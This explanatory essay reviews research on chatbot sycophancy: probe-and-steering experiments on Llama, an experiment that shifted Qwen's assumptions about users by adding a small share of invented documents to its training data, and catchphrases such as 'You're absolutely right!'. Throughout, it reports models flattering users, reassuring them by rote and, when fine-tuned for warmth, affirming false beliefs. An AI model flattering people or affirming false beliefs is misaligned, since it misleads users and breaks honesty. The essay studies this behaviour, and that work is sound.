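To test whether these assumptions affect the answers, Cheng and colleagues trained 63 linear probes on two Llama models. Each probe predicted a score on one of the nine dimensions from Llama's activity while it processed the message. Some of the scores came from GPT-4o and Gemini, whose internal activity outsiders can't examine. Those probes measure how well Llama's activity predicts another model's description of the user, not that model's internal assumptions.

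The probes worked well on new messages. The larger Llama's probes ranked a high-scoring message above a low-scoring one 81% to 85% of the time on average. Almost all the probes also responded as expected when the researchers added a sentence telling Llama to assume, or not to assume, that the user wanted something such as emotional support.

Cheng and colleagues then steered Llama's view of the user, and a judge model scored its answers from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy: comforting the user emotionally, suggesting instead of saying plainly, and accepting the premise of the question. When they steered Llama towards treating the user as someone seeking emotional support, its answers became steadily more comforting with all seven probes for that dimension. Steering it towards treating the user as someone seeking information made its answers less comforting.

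The effects on the other two kinds of sycophancy were less consistent. Steering towards "seeking validation" clearly made answers more comforting with at least six of its seven probes, but made them more indirect with some probes and less indirect with others. Most of the published results are rank correlations, which measure how consistently the score rises as steering gets stronger, not how much it rises, so even a perfect correlation of 1 could reflect a tiny rise. Cheng and colleagues say the overall difference in accepting the user's premise was small.

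The researchers expected an assumption that the user wanted objectivity to reduce sycophancy, but steering towards it had the opposite effect, generally making answers more indirect. They suggest that less objective answers are more opinionated and therefore more direct. The scoring also contributes, because the judge counts phrases like "You might want to try" as indirect, and a model that treats objectivity as setting out several options will use more of them. As a result, the users who most want a straight answer might get more hedging.

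Steering the assumptions also lowered a separate measure of answer quality by about 10%, while steering with probes for sycophancy itself lowered it by more than half in the worst case. The researchers take this as a sign that the assumptions help to produce the sycophancy. But they acknowledge that the directions may capture features of language that accompany an assumption, or that something else may cause both the assumptions and the sycophancy.

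A later experiment suggests that the link isn't simple. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI. The documents for each copy covered the same 1,625 situations but gave the users different motives. For example, a researcher who asks for a literature review wants to make findings accessible to others in one version and to mislead funders in another.

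Kumar and colleagues then asked the copies Cheng and colleagues' questions, using 300 requests for advice. The copy that had read about exploitative users was more likely to describe a user as seeking validation, yet its answers were the least sycophantic on all three measures. It described one user as treating the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". "Seeking validation" can describe someone who needs comfort or someone who is manipulating others to get it, and a model that assumes the user is manipulative may be less likely to offer comfort. So even if a model assumes that its user wants approval, it won't necessarily give any.

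### What people expect from a chatbot

Cheng and colleagues also tested the assumption that users want validation. They showed people the everyday worries phrased to seek reassurance. One group said what kind of support the asker was mainly seeking, and the other imagined asking an AI the question and said what they would mainly expect from it.

| Main kind of support | Seeking it from people | Expecting it from an AI |
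|---|---|---|
| Information, such as objective advice or analysis | 6% | 42% |
| Esteem, such as validation or encouragement | 65% | 36% |
| Emotional, such as empathy or comfort | 29% | 21% |

Esteem and emotional support together made up 94% of the answers in the first group and 58% in the second. For 50 of the Reddit posts, the figures were 68% and 54%. Cheng and colleagues call this the expectation gap. They argue that models learn from conversations between people, in which such messages usually call for reassurance, and don't account for people wanting different things from a machine than from another person.

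Part of the gap may come from the questions, which differed in more than the listener. The first group said what someone else was seeking, while the second said what they themselves would expect to get. A person may want comfort from a chatbot without expecting it to comfort them well. A second test avoided much of this problem by asking people what the author of a message wanted, describing it either as a message or as a message to an AI. People again thought authors wanted more information and practical help from an AI, so the difference is probably real, but that test doesn't show that it is as large as 94% against 58%.

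Even when they had an AI in mind, most people still expected some kind of reassurance in reply to these messages. A model that offers it is therefore responding to a need that some people have, though it misjudges a large minority. It could also offer both reassurance and information, an option the study didn't give people.

The explanation for the gap is untested too. To show that models learned the assumption from human conversation, researchers would need to check whether a base model makes it and how tuning changes it, because raters' slight preference for agreement could have produced or strengthened the assumption.

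### Is there a default user?

Most of this research measures what models infer about a user from cues, and there is less evidence about the user a model assumes before it sees any.

When Choi and colleagues asked Llama questions that depended on the user's country but gave no information about it, the model tended to assume the United States. This default could matter to someone in Kenya who asks about tax, but it is weak evidence of whether the person likes praise.

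Other defaults depend on how researchers look for them. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to "Write a story about me", the main character was almost always female. Holmov and colleagues averaged one Llama 3.1 model's internal representations of users over many conversations and found a default user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning. Two other small models produced the same profile. Only "well-meaning" came with high confidence. The difference in gender between the two studies suggests that Llama doesn't have one stable assumed user.

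Another weakness of the average is that much of it may have nothing to do with users. The representations of individual users were very similar to it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction. Only about a fifth of each representation, measured by squared length (1 − 0.9² = 0.19), was therefore specific to the user. But a language model's representations of almost anything tend to point in similar directions, so this similarity may not mean that the default dominates. Holmov and colleagues also say that the conversations they used probably shaped the default.

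Kumar and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can have general expectations about its users, because they created such expectations deliberately. After training on documents about exploitative users, Qwen attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Its expectations about users shifted even when the documents made up only 1% of the training text. Companies and journalists publish many accounts of how people use AI, so future models could learn from them to assume a particular kind of user, without any rater or developer choosing one.

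In existing models, the differences between prompts are much clearer than any such default. In Cheng and colleagues' study, models described anxious people seeking approval when given messages about personal conflicts, and creative writers when given general conversations. Those descriptions don't fit one fixed reader who always wants to hear "You're absolutely right!" A model could still have a weak general tendency to infer that users want approval, which would show mainly when a message is ambiguous. The Reddit posts can't be used to measure how common that tendency is, because the researchers selected them to provoke sycophancy.

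A model's description of the user may also differ from whatever affects its answer, and Cheng and colleagues found that having to write that description first could make replies more sycophantic. The main models they tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, are well behind the current ones, and they tested no version of Claude, which produced two of the most famous catchphrases.

They also didn't count catchphrases. The judge's instructions list "I completely understand where you are coming from" as an example of emotional validation, so steering Llama towards a user who needs support may well make canned empathy more common. Researchers could easily check whether steering also affects "You're absolutely right!" by taking an open model that uses the phrase, varying the strength of the steering, and counting how often the phrase appears in replies to programmers' instructions. If the rate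 hardly changed, the model would be using the phrase regardless of what it had inferred about the user.

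## Do particular catchphrases point to a particular audience?

Many people already read chatbots' phrases as clues to how companies see their users. In the Irish Times column *I’ve told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, Eastwood (2026) says the way companies have programmed AI implies a bleak view of human nature, as if "all we want is reassurance and flattery".

### The case for the inference

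People adjust how they speak to suit their listeners, so someone who heard only the staff in the New York department stores Labov studied could have guessed fairly well who shopped there. Companies tailor chatbots to their listeners even more by training them to give responses that people approve of. A chatbot that reassures everyone therefore seems to be addressing someone who needs reassurance, or who somebody thought would need it.

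The steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues give some support to the idea that catchphrases point to a particular audience. Llama's answers became more comforting when it treated the user as someone seeking emotional support, so a model's assumptions about the user can lead to a reassuring style.

Inferring the audience from the style is much harder. A chatbot's phrase has at least as many possible origins as a shop assistant's habit of telling everyone to have a nice day. Customers may like the phrase, head office may require it, or the assistant may have picked it up in a previous job.

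### When a phrase counts as evidence

A catchphrase is evidence that a model was tuned for a particular audience only if the phrase is more likely to appear when the model was tuned for that audience than when it wasn't. At least four other explanations are plausible. Raters may have liked the phrase for their own reasons, the model may have learned it from old text, it may be a clumsy translation, or a reward meant for something else may have accidentally reinforced it.

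Let $A$ be the explanation that the company tuned the model for people who need reassurance, $R$ the alternatives taken together, and $E$ the observation that the model overuses a reassuring phrase. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid R)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(R)}$$

Suppose $A$ and $R$ start at even odds, and the phrase has a probability of 0.6 under $A$ and 0.5 under $R$. The odds become 0.6 to 0.5, or 1.2 to 1, so the probability of $A$ rises from 50% to about 55%. The increase is small because the phrase is nearly as likely under the alternatives as under the audience explanation.

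The 0.5 is an average over the alternatives, some of which may predict the phrase better than $A$ does. The table below splits $R$ into four equally likely parts, with invented numbers that average 0.5.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of producing the phrase | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning for an audience | 50% | 0.6 | 54.5% |
| Rater taste | 12.5% | 0.8 | 18.2% |
| A reward that spread by accident | 12.5% | 0.5 | 11.4% |
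| Old training text | 12.5% | 0.4 | 9.1% |
| Translation | 12.5% | 0.3 | 6.8% |

Here the phrase makes the rater-taste explanation almost 50% more likely and the audience explanation less than 10% more likely. Someone who considered only the audience explanation would see that the phrase fits it but miss that rater taste fits better.

Seeing the phrase repeatedly doesn't help much either. If each of ten sightings were independent evidence, the odds would grow to $1.2^{10}$, about 6 to 1, and the probability to 86%. But all ten come from the same trained model and share the same cause. A user who has read "You're absolutely right!" a thousand times can be sure the model has the habit but has learned little more about why.

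Rater taste and tuning for an audience can also overlap. If a company picks raters who resemble its users, or trains on users' clicks, the raters' taste is roughly the audience's taste. To distinguish the two, the claim that a phrase reveals a model's audience has to mean that a company serving different people would have ended up with a different phrase.

### What each explanation predicts

Since a phrase on its own is so uninformative, we need to look at where it appears and how it changes.

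| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Tuning for an audience | The rate differs between products made for different people, between languages with different users, or with cues about the user |
| Rater taste | The phrase helps answers win comparisons and becomes commoner during preference training |
| Old training text | The base model already uses the phrase, which belongs to a certain period or kind of writing |
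| Translation | The phrase is odd in one language and ordinary when put back into another |
| A reward that spread by accident | The phrase starts out concentrated in one setting and then turns up where nobody wanted it |

The first row covers two possibilities. A model with a fixed assumed user would treat everyone alike, while a model that infers who its user is would change its style from person to person. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up*, an interviewee named Bekker describes the first kind, arguing that ChatGPT uses "the same general style" with everyone and that this can give people a false sense that it cares about them. This is an impression rather than a count, but if it is right, praise from ChatGPT doesn't show that the model inferred the user needs praise.

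ChatGPT does adapt to its users in some ways. In August 2026, a TechRadar writer told ChatGPT how much he disliked a character in a television series, and ChatGPT agreed with him and started swearing. According to Viltovsky's Russian summary of the case, *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, OpenAI had updated its Model Spec that week. Under the spec, models should avoid profanity by default, but the context, style or history of the conversation can override this without an explicit request. Some Reddit users said ChatGPT was matching the way they wrote. Another had never sworn at it and thought it was just trying to sound more human. Both accounts could be accurate, since strong feeling might prompt ChatGPT to swear even when the user doesn't.

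### "I will catch you steadily"

The Chinese phrase 我会稳稳地接住你, "I will catch you steadily", looks like a promising case for the audience explanation because it is openly about the listener's feelings. WIRED's May 2026 report set off much of the English coverage. Index.vn, a Vietnamese site that summarises the report, describes ChatGPT using the line when people ask it to solve a problem or make an image. Machine Heart's *Why ChatGPT Repeats ‘I’ll Steadily Catch You’* mentions replies that ended with the same promise after users asked for help with a product requirements document (a plan for what a piece of software should do). A longer version assures the user that ChatGPT is here and won't avoid them, retreat or run away.

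Some Chinese users illustrated the phrase by drawing ChatGPT as a giant inflatable airbag waiting to break someone's fall, according to Wilkins in *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*. Zeng Fanyu, a 20-year-old programmer in Chongqing, released a joke software project based on it, called Jiezhu ("catch"), on April Fools' Day. When Zeng asked ChatGPT to write code for the project, ChatGPT replied that it would catch him. OpenAI joined in that month by publishing a sample from its new image model that showed one of its researchers looking disappointed that the AI had learned the phrase.

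The Python version of Jiezhu adds an instruction to every request, telling the model to catch the user's input steadily. PyPI's *Jiezhu for Python*, the project's page in a public directory of Python software, includes an example of ChatGPT's autocomplete. The developer typed the Chinese for "please follow these requirements", and ChatGPT added a requirement to catch the user's input steadily so that no information is lost. It also added that if the input is too long, the model should still do its best to catch it. Here the phrase refers to handling data rather than comforting someone. But the software was already named after the phrase, so an autocomplete that had seen the name would be likely to produce similar wording.

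WIRED's reporters gave two main explanations, the first of which is translation. English speakers say "I've got you" both when they comfort a friend and when they pick up the bill, so it is a natural answer to a request for an image. The Chinese version is longer and keeps only the sentimental meaning. Linguists have noticed other English habits in chatbots' Chinese, including too many prepositions. If translation fully explains the phrase, we can't infer anything about Chinese users from it, because it began as a casual remark to English speakers.

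The second explanation is that therapy language has become popular in China, and that training on people's ratings rewards a model for sounding supportive. A page by Huang, a social worker at Academia Sinica's counselling service in Taiwan, supports part of this. It describes people on Threads sharing conversations in which ChatGPT had "caught" their emotions (接住情緒) and made them feel understood. So Chinese speakers use this verb for emotional support themselves, and some mean it as praise. A few may have picked it up from ChatGPT, which would make the evidence partly circular, but the word can't be purely a mistranslation if people find it so easy to use.

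The practical uses count against the idea that the model has read the person's mood correctly, because a promise of emotional support doesn't suit a request for a document. But they fit both translation and a fixed assumption about the user. "I've got you" does suit such a request, and a model that assumed every user was fragile would promise support even to someone who wanted a document.

Comparing languages would be a better test. If translation is the cause, ChatGPT should use "I've got you", or something close to it, in the same kinds of conversation in English, and the English and Chinese phrases should become rarer together when OpenAI changes the model. Wu and colleagues recommend matching English and Chinese prompts by purpose instead of translating them word for word, and they warn that a difference between two sets of prompts doesn't establish a cultural explanation.

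Other facts also make Chinese users' needs an unlikely cause. China blocks ChatGPT, and people there reach it through workarounds, so OpenAI probably didn't choose its style for them, though it has many Chinese-speaking users elsewhere. If users are right that Claude and DeepSeek now use the phrase too, tuning for an audience would have had to produce the same odd wording at three companies with different customers.

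Japanese users joke about the same kind of reassurance in different words, which they call "Chappy syntax" after a nickname for ChatGPT. Suzuki (2026), in ITmedia's *若者が選ぶ流行語「チャッピー構文」ってなんだ？*, gives a parody in which someone can't get out of bed on a Monday. The chatbot replies that the feeling is very natural and proves they enjoyed the weekend, gives three bullet points in support, and offers to go deeper into a five-minute morning routine. Other stock lines thank the user for speaking honestly or tell them that their reaction is actually healthy. In a survey of 600 people aged 15 to 29, Chappy syntax ranked third among the popular expressions of the first half of 2026. People have also used it to advertise alcohol and to write a love song.

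Parodies don't measure how often ChatGPT writes this way. Still, none of the Japanese lines that Suzuki lists involves catching anyone, so a bad translation of "I've got you" can't explain them. The Japanese and Chinese jokes both involve reassurance, and the most likely source is something that affects the model in every language. That could be an assumed user who needs comfort, or it could equally be the taste of raters, which is Suzuki's explanation. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) gives rater taste a little more support. It reports that models follow a template when someone asks for empathy, and that people like the results. Training on their ratings would favour the template whoever the eventual users were.

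### Does ChatGPT talk like a millennial?

A Business Insider columnist noticed that ChatGPT and Gemini kept calling things "chaotic" and "unhinged". The column, quoted in Briefly's *Is your ChatGPT feed 'chaotic' or 'unhinged'?*, treats both words as leftovers from how millennials wrote online in the 2010s, on the edge of a group that includes "adulting" and "heckin' doggo". Briefly's summary traces the habit to training text from that decade and adds other signs, such as em dashes and a taste for skinny jeans and avocado toast.

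This explanation is about whose voice ChatGPT imitates, not whom it addresses. If ChatGPT learned "unhinged" from articles that millennials wrote, the word may be evidence of who wrote the training text but not of who OpenAI expects to read the answers. Much of that writing also had millennial readers, so the voice may carry traces of a website's audience in 2014 rather than of the audience OpenAI has in mind.

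The columnist's experience slightly favours old text as the explanation. ChatGPT kept using "chaotic" while the columnist was trying to get it to write in newer slang, such as "jestermaxxing" and "frame mogged", until the columnist told it to stop. If it used the word to please millennials, it should have used it less when writing in a younger style. However, the columnist seems to be a millennial, given the remark that young people "make fun of us". ChatGPT may have picked that up from the conversation or from stored details, and used the word to suit this one reader. Anyone who infers ChatGPT's audience from their own chats has this problem, because ChatGPT may be adapting to them.

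The words are also poor markers of age. The columnist concedes that Gen Z uses both widely, so they would be unsurprising in a chatbot tuned for 20-year-olds too. Raters' ages could also matter, and the people Juzek and Ward recruited to stand in for raters were 30 on average. Before choosing among these explanations, it would be worth checking whether ChatGPT uses the words more than people writing now do, and whether the rate changes when the user mentions being 16 or 70.

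### Goblins and "You're absolutely right!"

The goblins are the only one of these cases in which the company has published its investigation, and OpenAI used much the same kind of reasoning in it. OpenAI argued that if the creatures were "simply a broad internet trend, we would expect it to spread more evenly", but they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality. That concentration was useful evidence because it was far more likely if the personality was involved than if it wasn't.

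The Nerdy setting's system prompt described a nerdy mentor and identified the other party only as "a human", so the reward was for a kind of speaker. Tuning for an audience would also have looked like a good explanation at that stage, because people chose the setting and perhaps enjoyed goblins. But it doesn't explain well why the goblins later spread beyond that setting, which we would expect if the reward's effect spread by accident.

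In early testing, GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins in Codex, which OpenAI itself jokes is quite nerdy. Someone who saw the goblins only there could easily have concluded that OpenAI had designed them to amuse programmers. That conclusion would have been wrong, however many people found it convincing.

"You're absolutely right!" is harder to judge because Anthropic hasn't published anything similar about it. The people who complained about the phrase were programmers, and Claude used it even when they had only typed "Yes please". A company trying to please programmers would be unlikely to choose that behavior, which counts against the idea that Anthropic tuned the phrase for Claude Code's users in particular. It might still have tuned Claude for a broader public and then put the same model into a programming tool.

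Raters' slight preference for agreement would explain the phrase about as well. If the phrase helps Claude act on a correction, as some programmers think, training on automatic checks could also reinforce it, even with no reader to flatter. To separate these explanations, someone could give the same model the same requests through Claude Code and the ordinary Claude app, then swap the two products' system prompts and repeat the test. If the phrase's frequency changed with the system prompt, that would show that the product's instructions mattered. If the phrase appeared equally often everywhere, it would look more like a general habit.

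### Comfort and what people use chatbots for

Perhaps chatbots sound like therapists because so many people use them as therapists. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's article *the big issue* cites a Harvard Business Review report that ranked "therapy/companionship" as the number one use of AI, followed by "organise my life" and "find purpose". The article also mentions a Reddit thread titled "ChatGPT has helped me more than 15 years of therapy", which has thousands of responses.

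The ranking shows the order of uses but not how common each one is, so even if it is right, the group of users that a reassuring style suits may not be large. With a hundred narrow categories, the top one could account for only 3% of conversations, and splitting "write code" into ten smaller uses would push it down the list without changing what anyone does. People are also more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a bad night than about one that reformatted a spreadsheet.

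Conversation records suggest that the most discussed use of chatbots isn't necessarily the most common. Cheng and colleagues had models describe the users behind 500 general conversations. A program that groups texts by topic then sorted 97% of the conversations into three groups, all about creative work or writing prompts for other AI tools. Reassurance didn't form its own group, although it did among the requests for advice. The conversations come from one collection, published in 2024, and the groups are based on models' descriptions of the users, so they can't show what share of people use chatbots for comfort today.

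Even an accurate figure could be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of conversations are about someone's feelings, and that the model uses a comforting phrase in half of those and in 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, the phrase would appear in 250 emotional ones and 475 others. About two thirds of its appearances would be out of place, although the model is ten times as likely to use it where it belongs. Users might conclude that the model assumes everyone needs comfort, when it distinguishes fairly well between those who want comfort and those who don't.

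Companies may not tune for the most common use. They might worry more about a rare conversation with someone in distress than about slightly irritating a thousand office workers. The published usage figures can't confirm or rule out such a choice. Evidence of it would have to come from the company's instructions to its raters.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test whether catchphrases point to a particular audience by changing only the stated audience and counting the phrases. They would take several hundred tasks, such as fixing a bug, planning a trip or answering a worried question about a headache, and give each to the model many times with different statements about the user. The statements should describe who the user is, not what the user wants, because "The user wants encouragement" is an instruction, and following it would show only that the model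 can follow instructions.

One group of prompts should contain an irrelevant statement, such as "I live on the third floor," because adding any sentence might change the answers. The table shows two possible patterns of results, with invented rates for "You're absolutely right!"

| Statement about the user | If the model addresses an assumed user who needs support | If the phrase is a general habit |
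|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| An anxious beginner | 13% | 12% |
| An experienced professional | 3% | 11% |
| Lives on the third floor | 12% | 12% |

In the middle column, the model treats a user it knows nothing about much like an anxious beginner. That would be evidence about its assumed user that the phrase alone can't provide. Suppose a pattern like this has a probability of 0.6 if the company tuned the model for people who need reassurance and 0.1 otherwise. Seeing the pattern would then raise the earlier 55% to about 88%, and any other result would lower it to about 35%.

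A comparison of audiences has to keep the task the same because phrases vary so much with genre. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Boggia that found this variation. If beginners asked for speeches and professionals asked for quick answers, a difference between genres would look like a difference between audiences.

The experiment would also need a lot of answers. With 100 per group, a fall from 12% to 6% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 per group, the margin is about 2.5 points. These figures assume that the answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same task aren't. Wu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. They also advise them to publish their prompts.

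A second set of prompts should change the speaker while keeping the listener the same. A model could write as a 45-year-old to a teenager, or as a teenager to a 45-year-old. If its use of "unhinged" varied with the speaker's age, the word would be part of the voice the model was adopting. If it varied with the listener's age, the millennial claim would have some support.

Changing the prompt can't fully test the audience explanation, because a company might have trained a model so firmly for anxious beginners that it reassures everyone, whatever the prompt contains. This would produce the right-hand column even though the audience explanation was true. To detect this, researchers would have to vary the audience during training. They could ask one group of raters to compare the same answers, telling half the raters that the readers are nervous students and the other half that the readers are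 engineers. They would then train one copy of a model on each set of ratings and ask both copies questions without stating an audience. If only the students' copy learned to write "You're absolutely right!", the intended audience would have caused the difference. If both learned it equally, the raters' own taste would be the better explanation.

Some published studies come close to the version with prompts. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) told models about the user's gender, culture and other attributes, and compared the empathy in their answers with answers given when no attribute was stated. It measured affective empathy (sharing a feeling) and cognitive empathy (understanding it). All the models expressed less of both when the user came from what the study calls Confucian culture than for any other attribute, so stating an audience can change how a model comforts people. But GPT-4o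 Mini's cognitive empathy fell for nearly every kind of user, which suggests that the presence of a description mattered as well as its content. That is why the irrelevant statement is worth including. A model also has to keep track of its audience to write for it, and when the study checked whether models could recall the user's identity, Llama 3 and GPT-4o Mini did so less faithfully than others.

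*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) gave two models 100 questions about relationships with other people, covering 12 languages. The models were either told "You are a native speaker" of a language or made to generate their advice in that language. With the instruction, they were more inclined to recommend confronting someone and less inclined to recommend redirecting the situation, and this held for all three wordings tested. Other differences, including how much emotion the answers expressed, weakened under one of the wordings. A style can therefore depend on the speaker a model imitates and the language it writes in, even when the question is the same. Because some differences also varied with the wording, the proposed experiment should not rely on a single way of describing the user.

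Neither study counted catchphrases or changed the audience during training. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues review, did change the voice by fine-tuning five models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. A company that wanted only a friendly voice could therefore end up with a flattering chatbot without deciding that its users needed flattery.
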